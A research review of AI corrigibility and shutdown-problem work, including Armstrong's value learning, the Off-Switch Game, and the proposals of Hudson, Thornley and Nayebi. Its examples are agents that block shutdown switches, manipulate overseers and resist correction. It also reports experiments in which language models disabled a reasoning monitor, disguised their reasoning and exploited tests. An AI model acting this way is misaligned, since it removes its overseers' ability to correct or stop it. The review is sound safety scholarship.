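Armstrong's 2012 post *Cake, or death!* gives the example of an agent that assigns equal probability to two objectives, giving people cake and giving them death. One candidate utility function, u₁, gives a point for each cake, and the other, u₂, gives a point for each death. The agent can produce either one cake or three deaths, but it can first ask its programmer which objective is right. Asking loses it no points, and the answer would settle the question.

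In the naive version, the agent weights each function by p(C(u) | e, a), the probability that u is correct given the agent's evidence e and action a. It doesn't know what the programmer will say, so both weights are 0.5 in every world it considers. If the answer is "cake", it will make one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If the answer is "death", it will produce three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1. Producing three deaths without asking is certain to yield 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. Like the realistic agent, it expects its utility function to change but judges outcomes by its current one.

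The second version uses p(C(u) | w), the probability that u is correct in world w, where w includes anything the programmer says. A cake now counts for a full point if the programmer says "cake", and three deaths count for 3 points if the programmer says "death". Asking is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent asks.

This removes the agent's aversion to learning but not its preference for the easier aim. Suppose the agent works out that the programmer would say "cake". Asking is now worth 1, because it would lead to one cake. If the agent doesn't ask, there is no answer, so both weights are 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. The agent therefore doesn't ask. Armstrong later compared this to a child who knows his mother would forbid him to take a cookie, but thinks taking one is fine until she actually forbids it.

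A commenter thought that an agent that can predict the answer should already know which world it is in. Armstrong replied that if nobody asks, the agent is in neither of the worlds that contain an answer. The commenter then suggested defining a world by what would happen under each of the agent's possible strategies. This seems to solve the problem, because the programmer's answer would then be a fact about the world whether or not anyone asked for it.

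Armstrong's own remedy is a condition called *conservation of expected correctness*. For every action a and every function u,

E[p(C(u)) | a] = p(C(u)).

The agent may expect an answer to move its weight on cake from 50% to either 0% or 100%, but the average of the possible results must still be 50%. If it already knows the answer would be "cake", it must give cake 100% weight now, and it gains nothing by keeping quiet.

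### Statements that mix values and facts

Conserving the weight of each objective is not enough when a statement is partly about values and partly about facts. In another of Armstrong's examples, the agent gets one attempt to produce either one cake or one death. One task is easy and always succeeds, while the other is hard and succeeds one time in ten. The agent doesn't know which task is easy or which product is right. An attempt has an average success probability of 0.55, and the product is right half the time, so the attempt is worth 0.275.

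Now suppose the agent is about to hear from someone it trusts that the right product is the hard one. Cake and death remain equally likely to be right, so the conservation condition holds. But the attempt is then worth only 0.05, or 0.1 if the agent later learns everything else. The agent would prefer not to hear the statement, and might silence the speaker.

Commenters objected that a Bayesian has no reason to avoid bad news. This is true of an agent that doesn't know what it will hear. If the speaker is equally likely to say "hard" or "easy", the expected value of hearing the statement is (0.05 + 0.5)/2 = 0.275, the same as not hearing it. If the agent knows the news will be bad, it should already have lowered its expectations. But a value learner follows the designer's rule, which may respond only when the agent hears the words, not when it learns that someone will say them.

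Armstrong proposed extending the condition to compound statements, such as "either cake is right and hard, or death is right and hard". The agent would then have to accept such a statement as soon as it knew it would hear the statement. Compensation terms also remove the reason for steering. In a note added to *Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong credits Christiano with showing that they solve this mixed problem too.

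### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues replace these conditions with two definitions. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the first answer as final. The banker's reward function is easy to satisfy and gives 10 points, while the doctor's gives 1.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if it works only by learning facts about the environment. There must be a rule, η, that gives the probability of each reward function R in each possible environment μ, such that after any complete history h

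P(R | h) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h), summed over the environments μ.

A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Whether the child's process meets these definitions depends on what the child believes about the parents:

- If they are sure to agree, but are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent just reveals which world the child is in.
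- If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable but influenceable. Each parent is equally likely to name either career, so the choice of parent doesn't shift the average. But if the parents would disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the career.
- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

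Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds in a limited sense, because by Theorem 4 any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, defined on a large enough set of environments. The counterpart gives the same average reward function after every history, so an agent would behave identically under both. For the second child, the counterpart uses some odd reward functions. If both parents would say "banker", for example, the correct function is 1.5 times the banker's minus half the doctor's.

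This equivalence offers little reassurance, because an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Each function keeps its probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because it will then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. By Theorem 4, some uninfluenceable process would lead to the same behaviour. The designer must therefore also check that the agent is learning the intended facts.

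A worse fault of riggable processes is that they can lead an agent to choose a policy that scores lower than another under every possible reward function. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother loses a point under both functions. The agent asks the mother because it then scores 10 − 1 = 9 under the banker function, while asking the father would score 1 under the doctor function. Yet asking the father would have given one more point under either function (10 instead of 9 for banker, and 1 instead of 0 for doctor). Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty* and prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it. By Theorem 7, a process is riggable exactly when its reward functions can be replaced with others, selected by the same evidence, so that the agent's best policy sacrifices reward in this way.

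### Learning what the answer would have been

A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. The agent might maximise whatever someone would have written in the envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. It can still write its own order, but doing so tells it nothing about what the other order would have been. In general, the designer chooses a default policy π and defines the correct reward function in each environment as the one the original process would have learned under that policy:

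P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h), summed over the complete histories h.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid, using Q-learning. The agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduces its reward by 0.1. The father is one square away and the mother is two. An ordinary learner weights the careers equally until it gets an answer, then adopts the first one it gets. The counterfactual learner's default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer is the correct one even if the agent never asks her.

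| What the agent believes | What the ordinary learner does | Score it expects | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
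| The parents agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner walks to the mother for an answer it already knows, because the weights change only when it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids a question whose answer would give it the harder objective. In the third, it asks the wrong parent because he is closer.

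The wire problem shows the same contrast. Suppose people already need either clips or staples, with equal probability, and the midnight switch only reports which. Jamming or pressing the switch destroys the report, so the agent would have to guess how to use its remaining 11 units. With s points for each staple, the three treatments of the switch compare as follows:

| Role of the switch | Keep | Jam | Press | What the agent wants beforehand |
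|---|---|---|---|---|
| It decides the aim | 6 + 6s | 11 | 11s | A convenient result |
| It reports an existing need | 6 + 6s | 5.5 or 5.5s, whichever is larger | 5.5 or 5.5s, whichever is larger | Information |
| It triggers compensation | 12 | 11 | 11, if pressing can fail | Neither |

When the switch is a report, the agent keeps its wire and leaves the switch alone for every positive s. It would, however, give up some wire to keep the switch working. With s = 1, a guess is worth 6 and a reliable report is worth 12, so the agent would give up as many as 6 units, while the compensated agent wouldn't give up any. *Learning values versus indifference* describes the trade-off: an agent with ordinary uncertainty about its values wants to preserve the learning process but may also want to manipulate it, while an indifferent agent doesn't care about learning at all.

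The designer of an uninfluenceable process must settle a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Even a rule as simple as asking a parent needs definitions of "asking" and "parent".

### The Off-Switch Game

If a button press is evidence about what people want, an agent may welcome being switched off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know what it is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, and has three choices:

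- Bypass the person and act, which gives U.
- Switch itself off, which gives 0.
- Announce the action and wait. The person then either switches the robot off, which gives 0, or lets it act, which gives U.

A rational person allows the action only if U is at least 0. The robot's incentive to wait is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The robot's gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is then worth 2, switching off 0 and waiting 6. Waiting helps the robot for the same reason that reading the sealed order before using the wire helped the wire agent.

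The result depends on a link between the button press and U. If the person pressed the button at random, waiting would be worth some average of U and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this result with the work of Soares and colleagues, in which the best outcome is an agent indifferent to the button.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10, the robot thinks it is good with probability p, which is at least one half, and the person judges correctly with probability r. Acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p + r − 1), so the robot waits only if r is greater than p. With r at 0.9, a robot that is 60% confident waits, but one that is 95% confident acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic person, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal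 distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers more readily if it is unsure and the person is reliable, so a self-driving car should not defer to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

With a fallible person, the robot will keep its off switch only if it has some uncertainty, as *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proves. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness faster when it has more actions to choose from. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites related work in which an agent that acts on a fallible person's inferred preferences can outperform one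 that follows literal instructions.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an AI and a person who each see only part of the situation. The AI always defers to a person who is better informed and never to one who is less informed. If it observes everything the person observes, it has no incentive to defer. Yet giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less.

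### When the agent has learned all it can

In the original game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

Suppose the wire agent thinks people are equally likely to need clips or staples, and they are about to shut it down and use the wire themselves. They are clumsy, so they would make only 8 of whichever product they need. If the agent has to guess, it can expect to make 6 useful items, so it prefers shutdown. But if it can use 1 unit of wire to block the button and then learn what people need by watching them, it can make 11 useful items, so it blocks the button.

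Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. So far, people benefit, since they get 11 useful items instead of 8. The danger comes from a faulty learning rule. Suppose people need tacks, but the designer left tacks off the list of candidates, so people press the button to install a better rule. Tacks are worth nothing under both of the agent's candidates, so it would give up almost all its wire to stop them. Soares and colleagues therefore object that uncertainty about the objective doesn't stop an agent from resisting correction of the rule by which it learns the objective.

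Making the agent permanently unsure of its objective doesn't help. If the agent can learn about its objective from people's behaviour, it can keep doing so without shutting down. If it can't, pressing the shutdown button gives it no evidence that it should stop. An agent whose doubts no observation can resolve maximises the average of the remaining candidate utility functions, as though that average were its fixed objective.

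*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange about this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*. Russell replied that the objection assumes a terrible prior, as in the article's example of an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only of their favourite colour. A sensible designer would start with a weak prior that doesn't rule out the truth. Russell also pointed out that continuing to observe is an action. If the AI isn't sure that people would allow it, perhaps because it is blocking a railway line, it has a reason to ask first, but there is no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

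According to Russell, the learned function does not have to be perfect. If it is close enough to the true one that people get at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they will probably still do far better than they would by their own efforts. Russell also rejected the complaint that learning human values only moves the problem up a level. He argued that it is progress in the same way that writing down a square-root algorithm is progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number.

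Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, but argued that nobody knows such a rule. Any rule that people can now state would settle on an average far from what they value. The AI could also stop deferring while still uncertain, once it expected that further evidence wouldn't be worth gathering, and it could foresee that point and defend itself in advance. Even a perfect rule wouldn't make the AI let people edit the rule, though the AI would be safe to leave in charge.

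The article traces the disagreement to whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct. If the true utility function is among the AI's candidates and the AI weighs its evidence well, it may be right to refuse shutdown. But this argument depends entirely on the prior, and people wanted a working off switch because designers make mistakes. In Carey's examples, a sign error leads a system to avoid its shutdown button, which shows that such a mistake can undo the argument for deference. Asking permission doesn't protect people from the mistake either, because the tack-blind agent would interpret a refusal as evidence about clips and staples. A seemingly small omission from the list of candidates can leave people with nothing they wanted, so Russell's 99.9% can't be taken for granted.

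### Whether uncertainty makes indifference unnecessary

Christiano defended ordinary uncertainty in the comments on *Proper value learning through indifference*. He argued that an agent with beliefs about what is really valuable can't change what is valuable by distorting the evidence, and that it will value information correctly. He saw no reason to replace this well-understood approach with compensation terms, which bring new problems. A commenter on Arbital's page about indifference argues similarly that the method treats symptoms, while corrigibility ought to follow from a kind of intellectual humility that nobody yet knows how to model.

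Armstrong replied that moral facts are not like physical ones. Under the rule that something is bad if and only if a human says so, an AI could avoid ever learning that anything is bad by killing everyone. The designer would want the rule to refer to what people would say without pressure or manipulation, and would then have to define those terms. Christiano answered that even a simple model can represent people's wishes as the cause of what they say. An answer that the AI forces has a different cause, so it is no longer evidence about their wishes. Another commenter doubted that an AI could easily tell where its influence enters a person's thinking. Christiano conceded that no current model could do this reliably, but thought that the designer would only need to describe one situation free of pressure, not define pressure itself.

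Yudkowsky argued for indifference elsewhere in the same thread, in reply to a commenter who also saw value learning as discovering a function that already exists. He said this works only if the AI thinks that nothing it does can affect whatever the designer has defined as the true function. Only a very advanced AI could use such a definition safely. For a young AI, it is much easier to refer to an input field that the programmers control, but the AI can affect both that field and the programmers' current intentions. Armstrong's method is meant to give this simple design some of the good properties of a design based on a definition the AI can't affect, which nobody can yet write down.

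In the terms of the 2020 paper, Christiano wants an uninfluenceable learner, and Yudkowsky accepts that such a learner would have no reason to steer. They disagree about what a designer can specify while the system is immature. The finding that processes open to modification are almost certainly riggable supports Yudkowsky's side. But compensation only partly solves the problem. An early agent with compensation terms would be indifferent to what is entered in the input field, so it would gain nothing by steering the entry, but it also wouldn't give up a single clip to keep the field working.

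## Designs that do not balance two utilities

Compensated agents leave the switch alone but make terrible bets about it, while agents that bet at the true odds usually have a reason to interfere. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that this is no accident. The proof concerns an event, such as shutdown, and a utility function U. It uses two conditions:

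- *Sane pure bets*: if actions A and B make the event equally likely and A has the higher expected U, the agent prefers A.
- *Weak indifference*: if A has the higher expected U given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers A.

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser can violate the second condition by choosing B when A would make the worse case much more likely. It then gives up utility in both cases to change the chance of the event, which is what designers want to prevent.

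In the proof, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to which of them wins. The agent sends a courier to one of the countries with a bet on one side or the other. The courier is so good at persuading kings to surrender that the country visited has only a 0.1 chance of winning. The courier charges 0.1 to deliver a bet against that country.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected U |
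|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Whichever country the bet is sent to, the "sane pure bets" condition requires the agent to bet against that country, because 0.8 is more than 0.1. Weak indifference requires the agent to send each bet to the country it backs, because doing so gains 0.1 whoever wins. These four preferences form a circle, so no agent with consistent preferences can have them all. The same construction works for any U that gives at least two outcomes different values.

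Weak indifference corresponds to the desiderata against preventing or causing a button press, and sane pure bets corresponds to the desideratum that the agent otherwise maximise u. A designer therefore has to give up some of the desiderata. Compensated agents violate sane pure bets, and realistic agents violate weak indifference.

A commenter doubted that the "sane pure bets" condition is always desirable. Suppose an AI whose task is to raise human intelligence can either run careful trials or release a virus that raises intelligence and also makes people love the AI. Almost nobody will press the button in either case, and the virus works sooner, so under this condition the AI would prefer the virus. The example is a good reason to allow some exceptions to the condition, but it doesn't justify an agent betting away all its wire.

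### When accepting correction conflicts with a fixed utility

In *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, Alexander Turner (TurnTrout) asks when an agent with a fixed utility function would let people change its policy. In his model, an episode lasts ten steps and ends in state A, B or C. The reward depends only on this final state. If the agent begins by disabling correction, it can then go to whichever state it prefers. Otherwise, people correct it and it has to go to the state they choose. The agent is *weakly corrigible* to a correction if at least one of its best policies allows it, and *strictly corrigible* if all of them do.

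The agent will object to people sending it to A unless A is already one of its favourite states. To be weakly corrigible whether people would send it to A, B or C, it must value all three equally, so it has no real goal. Strict corrigibility is impossible even for one correction, because the agent could always disable correction and go to the same state by itself.

The designer could instead give every outcome in which people correct the agent a higher reward than any outcome in which they don't. The agent would then never stop people from correcting it. But if they weren't going to correct it, it would manipulate them into doing so, just as an agent rewarded too highly for shutting down would press its own shutdown button.

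A commenter pointed out that a compensation term given at the moment of correction avoids both incentives in this model. Turner answered that manipulation would still be one of the agent's best policies, since a compensated agent has no reason to avoid it. Another commenter argued that the proof covers only functions of the final state, and that corrigibility is a preference about how an agent reaches that state.

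Turner suggested looking at rewards that depend on how the environment works. One example is *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of goals, compared with doing nothing. If an agent that does nothing will be shut down at once, avoiding shutdown changes that ability greatly and brings a large penalty. Turner says this works only in a narrow range of situations.

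In 2023, Turner added a note calling the analysis technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment". The analysis treats reward functions as goals and trained policies as optimal, whereas reward in training mostly adjusts a network's parameters. The same caution applies to any design whose guarantee describes what a perfect optimiser would do.

### Valuing each action as if the agent would refuse the update

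Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* first gives the agent a free choice between accepting and refusing any update sent through official channels, then makes the reward depend on a prediction. Hudson's companion post, *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, compares the first step to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button.

Let Q(s, a, refuse) be the total discounted reward, by the original goal, that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s, refuses any update and continues to pursue that goal. The transformed goal gives these rewards:

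R(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse)

R(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ,

where δ is a small positive bonus. The agent is *myopic*, meaning that it cares only about the reward for its present action. It receives that reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out, so nothing the action does can alter the reward.

In the wire problem, the original goal is to make clips:

| First action | Clips expected if it refuses | Clips expected if it accepts | New reward for accepting |
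|---|---|---|---|
| Clip now | 10 | 10 | 10 + δ |
| Keep | 12 | 6 | 12 + δ |
| Jam | 11 | 11 | 11 + δ |
| Press | 11 | 0 | 11 + δ |

The agent keeps its wire and accepts the switch. It has no reason to jam the switch, because its reward is already calculated as if it could refuse without penalty. Nor does it have a reason to press it, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives.

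This base preference needs no compensation term and doesn't include v. It resembles the preference of an agent that plans for a rare event blocking the signal, except that here the agent can actually refuse. Hudson notes that if an agent instead supposes that a very reliable button has failed, the remaining possibilities may involve gods, aliens or simulations, and its estimates become erratic.

Like a compensated agent, the transformed agent still bets as if its objective will never change, so the transformation does not preserve sane pure bets. The agent also has no reason to save anything for v, so it would convert its wire into the machine that makes 13 clips.

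### What the transformation guarantees

Hudson's main theorem applies to any *basic* goal, meaning one that places no value on what goal the agent has. It shows that the transformed goal is corrigible in the sense that the agent's best actions would stay the same if its goal were certain to survive official updates. Until someone requests an update, the agent also does as well by the original goal as an agent that pursues it directly. This second result assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal. Hudson also shows that no corrigible goal does better than the transformed one, judged by the original goal, when the original goal would survive official updates.

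The proof follows almost directly from the construction. A myopic agent loses nothing if its goal changes later, and accepting an update never lowers the reward for its present action.

The guarantee is only useful if the agent loses nothing by refusing. If people would respond to a refusal by cutting the power, the agent would do worse by refusing a request than by never receiving one, so it would have a reason to prevent the request. This is the same problem as with the bombs. Hudson acknowledges that the agent still has a reason to resist unofficial channels, and suggests that this matters less if the agent expects people to use the official ones first.

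To handle successors, Hudson lets the agent refuse updates to every agent it creates, and penalises it for creating any that aren't corrigible in the same way. The proof assumes a known list of actions that create such agents. Hudson doubts anyone can write a complete definition of creating an agent, but hopes training could generalise from examples.

### Experiments, and the cost of myopia

In Hudson's first experiment, an agent on a grid had to cross two tiles, one official and one unofficial, that would usually shut it down. It could disable each tile with a button, but the designers wanted it to disable only the unofficial one. With the transformed goal, the agent accepted official shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in the two settings where the official tile was active. That tile sent a shutdown request only 90% of the time, so the agent accepted almost every request. No other version accepted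 official shutdown in more than 10% of runs. An agent that couldn't refuse requests learned to disable the official tile instead, in 63% and 80% of runs.

In the second experiment, picking supervised unripe fruit usually led to an update that made the agent pick only ripe fruit. On grids with plenty of fruit, an ordinary agent refused the update about 95% of the time, while an agent with the transformed goal accepted it about 98% of the time. An agent that couldn't refuse updates mostly stayed away from supervised fruit. A large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation, but the agent sometimes ignored ripe fruit next to it and went looking for an update.

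Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected this plan. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still exploited the tests 92% of the time, which is consistent with the transformation's purpose of making a bad goal correctable without improving it. But the experiment shows only that models can follow a description of such a goal, which is easier than acquiring one through training.

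An agent that cares only about the immediate results of its actions would be of little use. Hudson avoids this by making the immediate reward a prediction of long-run results, but the agent then depends on the accuracy of that prediction. Hudson's post says the agent must sometimes actually refuse updates during training to learn what happens when it does. People can repeat important requests, and Hudson conjectures that the rate of refusal could fall towards zero.

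A commenter objected that learning these predictions takes many steps in an environment where the agent isn't yet corrigible, so it may be feasible only in simulation. Hudson replied that designers could start with a model that already understands the world well, and that the objection applies to training any advanced AI.

The same commenter questioned Hudson's assumption that the agent follows *causal decision theory*, which evaluates each choice by what it causes. The assumption matters because myopia removes the motive to preserve a goal only if the agent treats its present choice separately from its later ones. Reinforcement learning adjusts a whole policy, so the trained agent might reason about all its choices together, and language models can already adopt other decision theories. Hudson expects training to favour causal reasoning by default, and would train for it explicitly if it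 did not, but calls the reliance on causal decision theory one of the proposal's biggest theoretical limits.

### No preference about when shutdown comes

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Elliott Thornley, 2025) changes the structure of the agent's preferences. POST stands for *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*. A trajectory is one complete course of events, and its length is the time until the agent shuts down. A POST-agent can prefer 12 clips to 11 if both trajectories are the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

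A POST-agent's preferences are therefore *incomplete*, which is different from indifference. If an agent were indifferent between a short run with 5 clips and a long run with 12, adding a clip to the short run would make it prefer the short run. A POST-agent would still have no preference. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as preferring an option if it always chooses that option over the other, and as having no preference if it chooses between them at random.

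A standard objection to incomplete preferences is the *money pump*. An agent might swap the long run with 12 clips for the short run, then swap that for a long run with 11 clips, and end up worse off. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that such arguments need substantive assumptions that may be false. For example, the agent can avoid the loss by refusing any option it likes less than one it has already given up.

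Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, leads to a rule called *Neutrality+*. Suppose two options, X and Y, could lead to the same finite set L of trajectory lengths. The agent chooses X over Y if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l), summed over the lengths l in L,

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given length l. The probabilities of the lengths have disappeared. The idea is that if resisting shutdown has a cost, it makes the result worse at each length, and the agent sees no advantage in a longer life that could make up for this.

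To apply the rule to the wire problem, suppose that the midnight switch shuts the agent down and that jamming or pressing has a tiny chance of failing, so both lengths are always possible.

| First action | Clips if it stops at midnight | Clips if it runs on | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Keep | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Jam | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Press | 0 | 11 | 11 |

The agent makes clips now, and prefers keeping the wire to either jamming or pressing the switch. It needs no compensation term to leave the switch alone. But it would still make clips now if the chance of shutdown were one in a million, so it would almost always end up with 10 clips instead of 12. The designer can change the weight given to short runs by measuring u on a different scale for them, but that weight still won't follow the true probability.

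POST-agency therefore also gives up sane pure bets. Suppose the agent would keep running if Northland won and shut down if Southland won. It would then send the courier to Northland with a bet on Northland, because 1.0 + 0 is more than −0.1 + 0.9, even though the true expected utility of that choice is 0.1 and that of the alternative is 0.8.

### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, developed a reward function to train such preferences, called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. The agent plays a series of short episodes on grids that look the same to it. It collects coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. In episode i, collecting a coin of value c earns

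λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has chosen its present trajectory length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a trajectory of that length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, long and short. If the agent chose the long trajectory in the first two episodes, its reward in the third is multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses long again and by about 1.11 if it chooses short. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can.

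Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policies under this reward are as *neutral* and as *useful* as possible. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the lengths. Usefulness measures what share of the coins available at its chosen length the agent collects. Simple agents, each trained on a single grid, learned to be both neutral and useful.

Cullen and colleagues tested whether this carries over to situations the agents hadn't seen. They trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. Agents trained with two different algorithms scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. Their usefulness scores were 11% and 18% higher than those of agents trained on coins alone. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random helps prevent overfitting. A language model that chose between written descriptions of such plans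 scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

In a harder test, language models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Cullen and colleagues report that, after training, Qwen did so with an average probability of 0.30, down from 0.62, and Llama with an average probability of 0.23, down from 0.42. Before training, influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on 59% of prompts for Qwen and 53% for Llama, and afterwards on 1% or fewer. This is encouraging because the training didn't include this kind of choice, but an agent that satisfied the theory would never give anything up to influence shutdown.

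Thorstad argues that the high usefulness scores do not capture a loss of performance. A tax dodger might reason that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off if they haven't paid. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent similarly ignores its ability to lengthen its own run. Even if pressing the delay button would let it collect a thousand more coins, it presses the button only half the time.

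Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would be a more natural measure of usefulness. But an agent that scored well on it would have to prefer longer runs, and might therefore resist shutdown. They rely on Thornley's argument that Neutrality+ leaves agents useful in the ordinary sense. Thorstad has identified a drawback, though part of it comes from removing the motive to resist shutdown, as the design intends. The drawback is harder to accept when the extra time is harmless and the task needs it.

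Hudson makes a different objection, that POST-agents treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. In the wire problem, an agent with almost no chance of running past midnight would still give that possibility full weight and might spend its last hours preparing for it.

### From shutdown to a new objective

POST doesn't directly cover a switch from clips to staples. The agent runs for as long whether or not its objective changes, so all the trajectories can have the same length, and POST lets it have preferences between them. If it judges them by u, using the true probabilities, it jams the switch.

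A designer could count a change of objective as the end of the trajectory. Hudson treats changing an agent's goal as roughly equivalent to shutting it down and starting another. The agent would then be neutral about when the change happened, but it could still care about what came next. If people were going to replace its objective at midnight, it could prefer that the new objective also be to make clips. It would then have a reason to lobby for that objective, and to use up its wire before its objective changed to making staples.

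Preventing the lobbying would also require the agent to lack preferences between trajectories with different new objectives. Training could in principle reward it for choosing among these at random, but the designer would have to specify which objectives count as different. The published experiments vary only the time of shutdown. Even complete neutrality would not make the agent save wire for staples, because it would still compare trajectories with the same new objective by the number of clips.

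### Safety ranked above the task

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the agent a definite preference for keeping the switch. The agent's utility has five separate parts: deference to people, preserving access to the switch, truthfulness, low impact and task reward. The low-impact part extends attainable utility preservation to an agent's beliefs. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as an alternative to writing down all of human morality, so the safety parts don't have to describe everything people value.

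Nayebi ranks the five parts strictly by leaving large gaps between their weights, which is possible because the task reward is bounded. Suppose the wire agent gets 100 points for leaving the switch in working order and 1 point for each clip it expects to make. Jamming the switch is worth 11 points, keeping the wire is worth 100 + 6 = 106, and making clips now is worth 100 + 10 = 110. The agent leaves the switch alone without any compensation term, but it uses up the wire, because preserving access to the switch doesn't require preserving the materials that v will need.

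Because this agent maximises one fixed weighted sum, it bets sensibly by that standard but lacks weak indifference. Unlike a compensated agent, it will sacrifice clips to keep the switch available.

Nayebi's single-step theorem is set in the partially observable off-switch game. Another theorem covers agents that act over many steps and create other agents. It allows for small errors in planning and in learning each part of the utility, and it bounds the probability of violating any safety property while people still benefit overall.

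The objection that Soares and colleagues made to preserving shutdown behaviour at all costs also applies to this ranking. If the 100 points depend on the probability that the switch works, the agent will give up a clip for any improvement of more than one percentage point in that probability. With a weight of 10,000, it will do so for any improvement of more than 0.01 percentage points, and may use most of its wire to check the switch. The low-impact part can't prevent this because it ranks below access to the switch. With a smaller weight, the agent would use less wire on checking, but the designer would then be choosing how many clips to give up for a given gain in safety.

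The guarantees also depend on the agent keeping its design. Nayebi proves that if attackers can modify the agent, no general method can decide whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever finish, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable in general. An attacker could make the agent run some program and disable the switch if the program finishes. A method that could always predict whether such an agent would misbehave would therefore also solve the halting problem.

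The problem becomes solvable if it is limited to a fixed number of steps. Nayebi shows that a randomised procedure can then certify safety in a reasonable time, and that a *zero-knowledge proof* lets outsiders check the result without seeing the agent's private details. A program that disables the switch one step after that period would still pass, so people would have to repeat the check for as long as the agent runs.
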